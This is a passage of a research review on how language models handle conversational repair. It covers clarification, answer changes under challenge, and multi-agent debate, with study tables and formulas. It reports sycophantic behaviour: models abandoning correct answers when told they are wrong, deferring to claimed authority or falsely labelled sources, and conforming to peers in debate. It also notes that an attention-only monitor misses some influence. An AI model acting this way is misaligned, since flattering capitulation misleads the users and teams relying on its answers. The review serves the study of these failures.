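A question can prompt a repair only if the other party recognises it as a sign of trouble. In the puzzle experiment, GPT-4.1 told a human Worker where to place a piece, and the Worker asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it could not see the Worker's progress and moved on to the next piece. It could have asked the Worker to describe the board. GPT-4.1 also failed to retain repairs it had accepted. One person had to tell it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then repeat the correction for the same piece in the next puzzle.

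*Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models recognise repair by having them label repairs in two sets of recorded conversations, one French and one Dutch. The models' labels agreed only weakly with those of human annotators, and the models had particular difficulty with the turns that signal trouble. They relied more on the words in a turn than on its place in the conversation, and they wrote plausible but misleading explanations for their choices.

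Almost any phrase can initiate repair if it comes after the right turn, as "From selling cigarettes?" did, but the same words can serve another purpose elsewhere. *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (2026) counts 83 per cent of initiators as restricted offers in the Dutch recordings, where pairs matched unusual shapes. These offers are largely ordinary descriptions. In the French set, which is closer to free conversation, nearly half of the initiators were open requests.

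A specialised program can do much better. In *Mm, Wat?* (2025), Ngo, Rollet and colleagues trained a program to detect repair initiators in Dutch shape-matching conversations. Using words, voice and the turns on either side, it reached an F1 of 94.6 per cent, compared with 80.4 for a version that used only wording. The full detector still missed some initiators, including "sorry again?" and "with a sunshade", a candidate description spoken without a questioning tone. The researchers balanced the data so that repair initiators were about as common as other talk, which makes detection easier than it would be in real conversation. They also assume, without testing it, that conversational software misses users' repair initiators.

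Agents that exchange text have no voice cues, but they write in full sentences with question marks, so their signals should be easier to spot than a murmured "with a sunshade". Labelling a transcript is also a different task from taking part in the conversation. A model could answer "Which list?" well without being able to classify it as a restricted request. The puzzle experiment is therefore more direct evidence of a problem than the annotation study, even though it describes only a few exchanges with one model.

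### Why models carry on

The usual explanation is training. Developers train models to follow instructions and reward answers that people rate highly, and a question leaves the instruction unfulfilled. Shaikh and colleagues add that the reward systems used in training are known to score long answers higher. They also mention evidence that models follow instructions to some extent even before they are trained to, probably because so much of the text they learn from shows instructions being followed. Models may also, they note, be poor at working out what another party knows. These explanations are all plausible, but the study compares conversations and does not vary how a model was trained, so it cannot separate these causes.

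*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* offers more direct evidence. Small models trained with rewards tied to the use of information less often went ahead without clarification or ignored their teammates. Rewards can evidently change how often models ask, which makes it more likely, but does not prove, that earlier rewards discouraged asking. However, the models withheld information in 18.7 per cent of conversations after training, compared with 18.5 per cent before, so the same training may not make an agent more likely to volunteer a fact it holds.

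The evidence is firmer that models can ask but often don't without a prompt. On RIFTS, Shaikh and colleagues used their forecasting program to decide when to add an instruction to ask a question. With this method, a small Llama model scored 54 per cent, more than double the score of the much larger models without the instruction. Shekkizhar and colleagues' finding about task wording also supports this, as does *AM-Bench* (2026), which reports that clarification rates on underspecified tasks varied substantially with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *AM-Bench* estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise success by 15.3 percentage points, mostly because agents would finish more of the work and less because they would break fewer constraints.

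Madge and colleagues suggest that models need to reason about gaps in their knowledge before they can ask good questions. When they told Llama 2 to think step by step and showed it an example, it asked 327 questions instead of 276, and three relevant questions about the 16 ambiguous phrases instead of none. Yet on RIFTS the reasoning model o3-mini scored 25 per cent, the same as GPT-4o. This may be because Madge and colleagues told their models to look for ambiguity and Shaikh and colleagues did not. Reasoning may help a model work out what to ask once it has a reason to ask. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß also found differences between models in conversations about maths questions, some of which had no solution.

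In a team of agents, the remedy depends on why an agent doesn't say that it hasn't understood. An agent that doesn't notice a gap needs help detecting it, perhaps from a check that every file named in a message exists. The antitrust agent had already listed what it lacked, so it needed a rule requiring it to send such a list to its peers before filing.

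## What does a model do when its answer is questioned?

When a listener questions what a speaker said, the speaker can change it or stand by it. A language model can go wrong by standing by a wrong answer or by giving up a right one, and models differ in which mistake they mostly make.

### Three ways to question a maths answer

Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models 2,511 maths problems that had answers and 2,600 that did not. In one of the unanswerable problems, Faye puts −6 crayons and −21 pencils in each row. After the model replied, a script continued the conversation in three separate ways. One was "Are you sure?" Another named the model's answer, as in "Are you sure that 12 is correct?" The third was always "Shouldn't it be 36?", because 36 was a plausible size for an answer but never the right one.

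These correspond only roughly to an open request, a restricted request and a restricted offer, because someone who says "Are you sure?" is questioning whether an answer is true, while someone who says "Huh?" or "Who?" is asking what the speaker said or meant.

The right response to an unanswerable problem was to say that it had no definite answer, but the models gave a number instead 55 to 82 per cent of the time. Between 42 per cent (Phi-4) and 70 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of these replies still mentioned that something was odd about the problem, according to a simple classifier that was right only three quarters of the time.

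The table shows what happened next. The ranges cover the three kinds of challenge.

| Model | Answerable: right at first | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Unanswerable: right at first | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | under 1% | about 5–10% | 41% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 0–3% | about 5–10% | 45% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 2% | 12–24% | 42% | 13–46% |
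| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95% | 31–43% | 62–70% | 18% | 45–52% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 8–37% | up to 62% | 40% | about 20–30% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 seldom changed their answers when questioned. They therefore kept most of their right answers, but they also repeated between 72 and 92 per cent of their wrong ones. The DeepSeek model corrected about two thirds of its wrong answers to answerable problems and gave up a third or more of its right ones.

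Claude kept nearly all its right answers to answerable problems but was much less consistent on unanswerable ones. When the script asked if it was sure, Claude withdrew 34 to 46 per cent of the numbers it should not have given. When the script suggested 36, Claude withdrew only 13 per cent, and it answered 36 to 1,127 of the 2,600 unanswerable problems. GPT-4o did not show this tendency to adopt 36. A person who proposes an answer to an incomplete problem may know the missing fact, so accepting the number is not entirely unreasonable, but it would be more sensible to ask where it came from.

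In the experiment, a script played a human user, so the results do not show how a model responds to a challenge from another agent. Some of the correction rates are also based on few cases, because Claude got only about 50 answerable problems wrong.

The paper's figures also conflict. Its appendix lists average accuracy on answerable problems after a challenge as 37 per cent for DeepSeek and 40 per cent for Mistral. The percentages in the main text imply about 62 per cent for DeepSeek and at least 65 per cent for Mistral. Both models lost many right answers on either set of figures, but it is unclear how many.

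### When a challenge is worth making

The script questioned every answer. A useful challenger would question wrong answers more often than right ones, and the formula given earlier for needless challenges can be extended to cover this. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first. The challenger questions a share *s* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones. With *c* now standing for the correction rate and *e* for the corruption rate, the change in accuracy is

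(1 − a)sc − afe.

This is positive only if

(s/f)(c/e) > a/(1 − a).

The first ratio measures how well the challenger picks its targets, and the second measures how well the author responds. The right-hand side is the odds that an answer was right to begin with. At 95 per cent accuracy those odds are 19 to 1, so the product of the two ratios has to exceed 19.

Lachenmaier and colleagues found, for example, that DeepSeek was right at first on 95 per cent of answerable problems. After "Are you sure?" it gave up 43.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected about 66 per cent of its wrong ones. They do not report the net effect, but their percentages imply that questioning 1,000 answers would correct 33 and lose 412, lowering accuracy from 95 per cent to about 57 per cent.

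Suppose instead that a challenger spots 80 per cent of the errors. It questions 40 of the 50 wrong answers, and the model corrects about 26. The challenger does some good only if it costs fewer than 26 right answers, which means that

f < (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.66) / (0.95 × 0.434) ≈ 0.064.

So it must question fewer than about 6 per cent of the right answers, or about 60 out of 950.

For a single answer, the condition means that a challenge helps on average if the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds *e*/(*c* + *e*). For DeepSeek this threshold is about 40 per cent, so a reviewer with only a slight suspicion that an answer is wrong should not challenge it.

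On unanswerable problems, the same readiness to change answers raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 18 to 54 per cent. The challenges contained no more information than before, but the model had many more wrong answers to change.

The formula's assumption that *c* and *e* are fixed is probably too generous, because a challenger will tend to question answers that look shaky, and models give those up more easily. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that a model's confidence in a right answer partly predicted whether it would abandon that answer. Even so, the small model Qwen3-4B gave up 11 per cent of the right answers in which it had at least 90 per cent confidence.

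Lee applies the same condition to the case where every answer is challenged, and shows that *c* and *e* depend on how much the model may write before it gives a final answer. The challenge was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens for its reply to general-knowledge questions, it corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43 per cent, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The share of right answers it gave up increased much less, from 8 to 14 per cent. Demanding a quick yes or no may therefore prevent many of the corrections a challenge could produce.

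Another model in Lee's study, OLMo-2 7B, began about four fifths of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but then usually kept its answer. An agent that read only the concession would conclude that the repair had worked.

### Giving way without a reason

A model may change its answer under one kind of challenge but not under another. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 hard reasoning and maths questions, then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" regardless of the model's answer. The table shows the number of right answers.

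| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (lost 72, gained 6) | 114 (lost 30, gained 11) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (lost 9, gained 10) | 49 (lost 93, gained 11) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (lost 2, gained 7) | 166 (lost 14, gained 11) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (lost 6, gained 12) | 77 (lost 14, gained 18) |

The polite question halved GPT-5.2's score but did not lower Claude's. The flat contradiction lowered Claude's score drastically, but hurt GPT-5.2's less than the question did. A corruption rate measured with one phrase may therefore be badly wrong for another, even in the same model.

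Specialised training doesn't necessarily help. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that, when told they were wrong, chemistry models gave up 22 to 32 per cent of their right answers and corrected only about 6 per cent of their wrong ones. Although the models were initially right on just 29 to 42 per cent of questions, challenging every answer would still lower their accuracy at these rates.

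Models that unduly agree with a user often seem unable to check what the user has said, although researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which suggests that the models are trying to please. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user push a wrong answer for three turns. With reasoning switched off, eight recent models adopted the user's answer in 1.3 per cent of conversations about easily checked facts. On logic puzzles, they adopted it in 6 per cent of conversations when a single clue could refute the user, and in 48 per cent when refuting the user took 12 or 16 clues.

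Yang and colleagues also used each model's results in other conversations to work out which puzzles it could solve. Models adopted the user's answer 3.5 per cent of the time on hard puzzles they could solve reliably, and 35.5 per cent of the time on hard puzzles they mostly got wrong. Much of the apparent deference to users is therefore models replacing one wrong answer with another.

When Yang and colleagues set two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to reason as much as possible, neither adopted the user's answer in any of about 1,200 conversations about puzzles and equations. The models could now solve nearly all the hard puzzles. This is the best evidence that stronger models can withstand unsupported challenges on problems they can check. But the user in these conversations was always wrong, so a model that ignored every challenge would have got the same result.

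Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, dealt with this by having the user argue for the right answer when the model was wrong and for a wrong answer when it was right. They then separated two things that a simple rate of giving way mixes together. One is how readily a model gives way at all. The other is how well it distinguishes good challenges from bad ones, which they measured as

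d′ = z(H) − z(F).

*H* is the share of correct challenges that the model accepts, *F* is the share of incorrect challenges that it accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. For example, a model that accepts 90 per cent of correct challenges and 40 per cent of incorrect ones has a *d′* of about 1.5. A model that accepts 60 per cent and 10 per cent has the same *d′*, since it accepts fewer challenges of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart.

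Two GPT-6 models, Luna and Luna Pro, scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave way in at most a quarter of conversations where the user was wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in at least 96 per cent of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, so its corrections don't show that it could recognise its mistakes.

### Does it matter how the challenger puts it?

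These experiments are relevant to three of the five predictions from conversation analysis. The prediction that needless challenges do harm has good support, but the amount of harm varies enormously. It was severe for GPT-5.2, for DeepSeek's distilled model and for Claude when told that it was wrong, and nearly absent for GPT-4o on answerable maths. As models get better at checking their own work, needless challenges should waste more time but make them abandon fewer right answers.

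The maths experiment gave mixed support to the prediction that specific repair initiators work better than open ones. Mistral kept 92 per cent of its right answers when the question named the answer, and 64 per cent after a bare "Are you sure?" It also made the most corrections when the question named the answer. On answerable problems, naming the answer raised the share of right answers that DeepSeek kept only from 57 to 61 per cent. On unanswerable problems, DeepSeek gave up more of its right responses when the question named them (27 per cent) than when it didn't (12 per cent). The form of the question made little difference to GPT-4o.

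Naming the final answer is a poor test of specificity, because a maths problem has only one final answer, so naming it adds no information about what the user doubts. A better test would be to name the step that looks wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) came closer by planting a single error in each of many long answers, mostly about code and maths. Two models then tried to improve these answers with different amounts of help, and another model judged whether the error was gone.

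| What the model learned | Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error | Qwen3-8B fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| That something was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Each step towards more specific feedback helped, and it helped the weaker model most. But every answer contained an error and all the feedback was accurate, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues could not measure how much harm a mistaken challenge does.

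*CriticGEC* (2026) describes a system in which one model corrects the grammar of Chinese sentences and another criticises the corrections. When the critic gave only the message "Incorrect; please try again", the first model caught slightly more errors but also made many more changes that it should not have made. When the same critic described the problems in full, the score rose to 46 out of 100, from 19 without a critic, on a measure that heavily penalises needless changes. This comparison is close to the fair test of specificity proposed earlier, except that the full criticism included reasons as well as locations. Detailed criticism from a critic without special training lowered the score. Precise criticism is therefore useful if the challenger is usually right about where the problem is, which fits Li's finding that models did worse when given their own faulty guesses as hints.

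The prediction that pointing to a possible error is safer than supplying an answer is harder to judge. When Basta and colleagues neutrally asked models to double-check, without proposing another answer, the models changed between 0 and 21 per cent of their right answers. Every message that argued for a particular wrong answer led every model to change more of its right answers than this. Those messages also told the model to change its answer, so the proposed answer may not explain the whole difference. But *Not One Belief* (2026) varied disagreement and the proposed answer separately, and found that the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect on short factual questions.

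Two results don't fit the prediction well. DeepSeek gave up fewer right answers to answerable problems when the script offered 36 (31 per cent) than when it only asked "Are you sure?" (43 per cent). A fixed 36 is often easy to reject, though, so this result may not hold for offers in general. Claude gave up 93 of its 131 right answers when told "You are wrong!", even though that message proposed no replacement. The prediction therefore needs narrowing. An open question is usually safer than a wrong replacement, but flatly telling a model that it is wrong can be just as harmful.

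Asking is safer, but supplying a replacement answer corrects far more errors when the replacement is right, as Qwen3-8B's rise from 66 to 81 per cent shows. So a challenger that has just read the answer in a file should give both the answer and the file, while one that only doubts an answer does better to ask about the part it doubts.

### Challenges from other agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give some reason to think that it also applies to agents. The researchers showed four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, false claims from several sources. The models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. They followed it much more often when it came from an apparent expert or a lookup tool. It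 made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which counts against the idea that the models were mainly seeking approval.

If so, an agent's message may have more or less influence than a user's, depending on how the software presents it. A doubt from "another assistant" may have little effect, while the same words presented as a tool result or labeled "verification report" could be hard for the author to resist.

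*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to agents challenging one another. The researchers had models write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions, then showed these arguments to models that had just answered correctly, with no hint that anybody disagreed. The share of correct answers that the models then changed ranged from 17.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 changed 23 per cent. All the models ran with reasoning switched off.

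When Nikeghbal and colleagues mixed authors and challengers, the identity of the challenged model explained 77 per cent of the variation in these rates, and that of the model that wrote the argument explained 12 per cent. In the break-even condition, *e* therefore depends mostly on the author. A designer who wants fewer good answers overturned may gain more by choosing a steadier author than by making the challenger gentler. Telling models that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session raised the rate by another 7 points on average. A reviewer running on the same model as the author might therefore be more persuasive, if the author knows the review came from the same model.

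Working as an agent does not seem to make a model more likely to stand by its answers. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models in agent set-ups changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 per cent when the user insisted on something false. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models under pressure from several peers do not reliably tell misleading peers from helpful ones.

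### Teaching a model when to hold and when to yield

Training models to keep their answers under pressure can also make them less likely to correct wrong answers when given evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on pairs of better and worse replies. In one set of pairs, the better reply kept a right answer under pressure. After this training, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned on fact-checking questions fell by 33 percentage points. But when it was wrong and received a passage containing the evidence, the rate at which it corrected itself also fell, by about 50 points.

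Training on examples of both holding under pressure and yielding to evidence worked better. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) had already built a training set on the same principle. Yet in Ma and colleagues' experiments, none of the four models improved in both respects on all four sets of questions. They found that many of the same internal components were active when a model yielded to pressure and when it yielded to evidence, which may be why it is hard to suppress the first and keep the second.

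Commercial models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 adopted a conflicting answer from the user only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the answer came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it 27 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 98 per cent. For half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the conflicting answer was right. Opus 5's resistance to users looks like a strength, but the model also seems too reluctant to accept corrections from a reliable source.

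Instructions have much the same drawback. Basta and colleagues told models to change an answer only if the change held up when they re-examined it or rested on something they could check. When users claimed authority, this cut how often Llama gave in to users who were wrong from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also cut how often Llama accepted corrections from users who were right, from 99 to 38 per cent. GPT-6 Luna became less willing to change its answers but no better at telling when it should.

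Another approach is to have an agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the challenge, as *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) does. The agent can then compare the challenge with a record that the challenge has not influenced. In a team, a challenger could also use this record to question one claim instead of the whole answer.

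Models also behave differently when they have something definite to check. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents, which were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Simulated users pressed them with claims of authority, invented sources and plain repetition. Five of the seven never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each, and they still served nearly all the verified users. One of the five was Llama, which had given up almost every right answer under pressure in the first experiment. This time it had a policy that defined what evidence counted and a system report that showed whether that evidence was there. When a peer questions an agent's figures, the agent could similarly reopen the source file or rerun the calculation before it replies.

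## Does debate between agents correct errors or spread them?

A debate gives an agent several peers' answers at once, where a questioning user gives it a single challenge. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that most later studies follow:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the others' answers.
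2. The software copies the other agents' full responses into each agent's context and asks it to use them "as additional advice" and give an updated response.
3. The agents all reply at the same time, and the software repeats the second step with the new responses for a set number of rounds.
4. The group's answer is the one the agents have agreed on or, if they still differ, the one that most of them give.

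In one example, agents must find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent settles on 40 rubies by trial and error and answers 225. The second calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly answers 595. After reading this, the first agent accepts the 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 560. In the next round it adopts 595.

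Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. Debate scored 82 per cent on arithmetic, compared with 67 for a single agent, 72 for an agent that reviewed its own answer and 69 for a majority vote without debate. On school maths, debate scored 85 and the vote 81, a gap within the margin of error. Some groups reached the right answer after every agent had started with a wrong one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

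### Whole answers instead of questions

A person who read the first agent's solution might have asked, "Why 40 rubies?", giving the agent a chance to find its own mistake. In the debate, the agent received a complete rival solution instead. Agents in a debate don't have to say which part of another's answer they doubt or explain what they meant. Debate is closer to other-correction than to self-repair because, although each agent rewrites its own answer, its peers have already supplied the replacement.

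The closest human parallel may be embedded correction, as when the customer switched from "wales" to "threads". But debating agents are also told to update their answers, whether or not anything looks wrong. Every answer is therefore challenged in every round. By the break-even condition for challenges, this helps only if agents are sufficiently more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones.

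The timing also discourages questions. All the agents write at once, so an agent that asked a question would have to wait a round for a reply, and the next instruction would again be to give an updated answer.

### Does debate beat a vote?

A debate collects several answers and lets agents influence one another. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated these two parts with a mathematical model and experiments.

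In the model, an agent attaches a weight to each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Whenever the agent sees an answer, including its own, it adds 1 to that answer's weight. Let α be the weight on the right answer, *S* the total weight, *N* the number of agents and *C* the number who have just answered correctly. The agent's chance of being right then moves from *p* = α/*S* to

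p′ = (α + C) / (S + N).

If all the agents have the same *p*, the expected number of right answers is *Np*. Since α = *pS*, the expected value of *p′* is

(pS + Np) / (S + N) = p.

If five agents each have a total weight of 10, with 6 on the right answer, each answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. On average, three of the five are right. When each agent adds the five answers to its weights, the right answer has 9 out of 15, which is still 60 per cent. If all five happen to be right, its share rises to 73 per cent, and if only two are, it falls to 53 per cent. Individual groups move towards the truth or away from it, but the average over many groups stays the same, so the process is a martingale.

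Voting does better than debate in the same model. If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right 68 per cent of the time. If the five debated until they all agreed, the group would be right only 60 per cent of the time, because the debate would not have made the average agent more accurate.

However, the model leaves out the main reason for holding a debate, which is that agents can respond to each other's arguments. Its agents only count answers, so a sound proof influences them no more than a lucky guess. They also start with identical beliefs, and each of them sees every answer. Choi and colleagues proved that exchanging answers does not help on average when agents cannot tell good answers from bad ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models can tell them apart.

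Their experiments used five agents and seven tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72 per cent accuracy, the best form of debate 74 and a simple vote 77. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62, 70 and 72 respectively. On four tests, three GPT-4 agents did about equally well with a vote or a debate. The average debater's accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round on most tests, as the theoretical model predicts, although Qwen's fell from 49 to 40 per cent on formal logic.

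Those flat curves seem to begin after the first exchange, so they may leave out the largest change. Qwen got 81 per cent of arithmetic questions right working alone, but the debaters averaged 54 per cent in the first round plotted. The token limit may explain part of the drop. Choi and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per response, and Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) later found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that a newer Qwen model reached that limit before giving its final answer in 28 to 50 per cent of responses.

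Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how software extracts the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' method of extracting answers from text, debate beat voting on school maths by 75 per cent to 67. Voting won by 94 per cent to 89 when they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore have come from the software failing to recognise right answers.

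*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods under the same conditions. The table gives average accuracy over seven text-based tests. The vote used five answers, and the debate followed Du and colleagues' procedure with three agents. In the last column, one agent had to argue against another.

| Model | One answer | Vote | Debate | Debate with assigned opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
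| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

Debate and voting scored within about a point of each other. Assigned opposition did worse than a single answer with every model. This fits the prediction that needless challenges do harm, though the method also differs from ordinary debate in other ways. Li and colleagues also report that agents tended to reinforce one another's errors, and that the step that produced the group's final answer often overlooked valid reasoning in the debate.

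### What moves an agent that reads its peers

Batra and colleagues measured the effect of seeing peers' responses by comparing debate with a control called reflection. In both, three copies of a model answered a question and then reconsidered their answers for three rounds. Debaters received a message containing the others' latest responses, while agents in the control received the same message without those responses. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgment and safety.

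The researchers first asked when an agent decides on its answer. They took cases in which an agent had changed its answer. In each case, they deleted the agent's written reasoning and forced it to choose immediately after reading the round's message. They then checked whether this forced choice matched the answer the agent had eventually given.

| Changed answers already fixed before the agent wrote any reasoning | Debate | Reflection |
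|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half to two thirds of the changes in debate were therefore predictable before the agent wrote anything. The agent had often decided before it wrote its explanation, so a transcript in which it appears to weigh its peers' arguments may not reliably show why it changed its mind.

The agents may still have considered their peers' reasoning, since they had read it before the researchers forced a choice, and a model can process an argument as it reads. Debate also gives the agent a specific alternative, whereas an agent reflecting alone has to come up with one. In a further control on Qwen, inserting neutral filler before the forced choice left the gap between debate and reflection intact. In another, inserting reasoning about a different question shrank the gap from 43 points to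 under 5, but mostly because the figure for reflection more than doubled, to 48 per cent, which makes that control hard to interpret.

Batra and colleagues next tested the effects of a peer's answer and its reasoning separately, measuring the odds that an agent would choose the peer's answer over its own previous one. On Qwen, seeing only the answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8, and seeing only the reasoning by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the reasoning accounted for 69 per cent of the combined influence on Qwen and 60 per cent on Gemma. These figures may overstate the effect of the reasoning itself, because the researchers removed only the final-answer line, and the text above it will often have revealed the answer.

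The peer's description also mattered. The researchers described the peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing the track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds by 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. Changing the peer from an ordinary member of the public to a professor multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

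Giving more weight to a good record than to a title is sensible, but the agents had only the description to go on. A team could use such descriptions to direct attention to members that have done well on similar work, but a false one would work just as well.

A text also had more influence when it was labeled as the agent's own. Swapping the labels so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's previous response roughly doubled the odds of the agent choosing that text's answer on Qwen and nearly quadrupled them on Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the message made almost no difference. The effect of the label fits Tsui's finding that models correct errors less often when the errors appear in their own replies.

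Batra and colleagues also tested how the influence travels inside the models by blocking attention to the peers' messages. Attention is the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text. Blocking it removed all the influence in Llama and Gemma but only 80 per cent in Qwen, which also has layers that carry information forward by another route. A monitor that tracked only attention would miss the remaining influence in Qwen.

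### More agreement, including on wrong answers

Debate had a small effect on group accuracy. On questions with a reference answer and a fixed set of options, accuracy for Qwen rose from 88.0 per cent in the first-round vote to 89.2 per cent after three rounds of debate. Accuracy also rose by 1.2 points for Gemma and by half a point for Llama, though the Llama result was statistically inconclusive.

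Debate had a clearer effect on agreement. All three Qwen agents gave the same wrong answer to 6.6 per cent of the questions after reflection and 9.8 per cent after debate. For Llama, the figure rose from 11.8 to 19.2 per cent. The increases across the three models ranged from 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

When these groups began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 73 to 83 per cent chose the initial majority's answer. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen groups ended unanimous on that answer 76 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 54 per cent after reflection.

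Longer debates produced even more agreement. After twelve rounds, Qwen agents agreed on 99 per cent of questions, compared with 84 per cent after reflection. When agents agree on nearly every question, their agreement no longer helps distinguish reliable answers from doubtful ones.

There is a simple way to express how much independent opinion a group retains. Suppose *n* voters are equally accurate, and ρ is the correlation between any two voters' being right. If *v* is the variance of one vote, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent voters has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters,

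n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent voters. Adding more agents of the same kind helps very little, since even a hundred would be equivalent to just under two.

Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters the agents were equivalent to on questions where they had initially disagreed. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 for three agents reflecting alone. The debate figures correspond to correlations of 0.9 or more. The agents had lost most of their independence by the third round.

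When the value is near 1, the agents' final agreement counts as roughly one opinion. This isn't necessarily a failure, because three agents who have all found the right answer are also perfectly correlated. A designer who wants three separate opinions should record each agent's answer before the agents read one another's.

### Conformity and second thoughts

An agent that changes its answer in a debate might have changed it anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with five GPT-4o agents, which answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic subjects. The agents disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. On 1,040 of these disputed questions, each agent reconsidered its first answer three separate times, starting from that same answer each time but with a different kind of information.

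| What the agent had when it answered again | Changed its answer | Average agent right, disputed questions | Majority vote right, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First answers) | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| No information about peers | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

More than a third of answers changed when agents reconsidered them without any influence from peers. By Hao and colleagues' counts, this corrected 22 per cent of the wrong answers and made 24 per cent of the right ones wrong. It raised accuracy only because most answers to the disputed questions were initially wrong.

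In the strict sense, an agent conforms when it keeps its answer after reconsidering alone but then adopts a peer's. Of the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer alone, it adopted a peer's answer in 960 (29 per cent) after seeing what the others had chosen. Of these changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In another 487 cases, the agent adopted a peer's answer only after also seeing its peers' reasoning. These changes introduced slightly more errors (166) than they corrected (146).

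Chance probably accounts for some of this apparent conformity. Each agent reconsidered alone only once, and GPT-4o's answers vary between identical runs. When the researchers sent the model the same question several times on another hard test, 22 per cent of pairs of answers differed. An agent that kept its answer in the control run might have changed it in another run without hearing from other agents.

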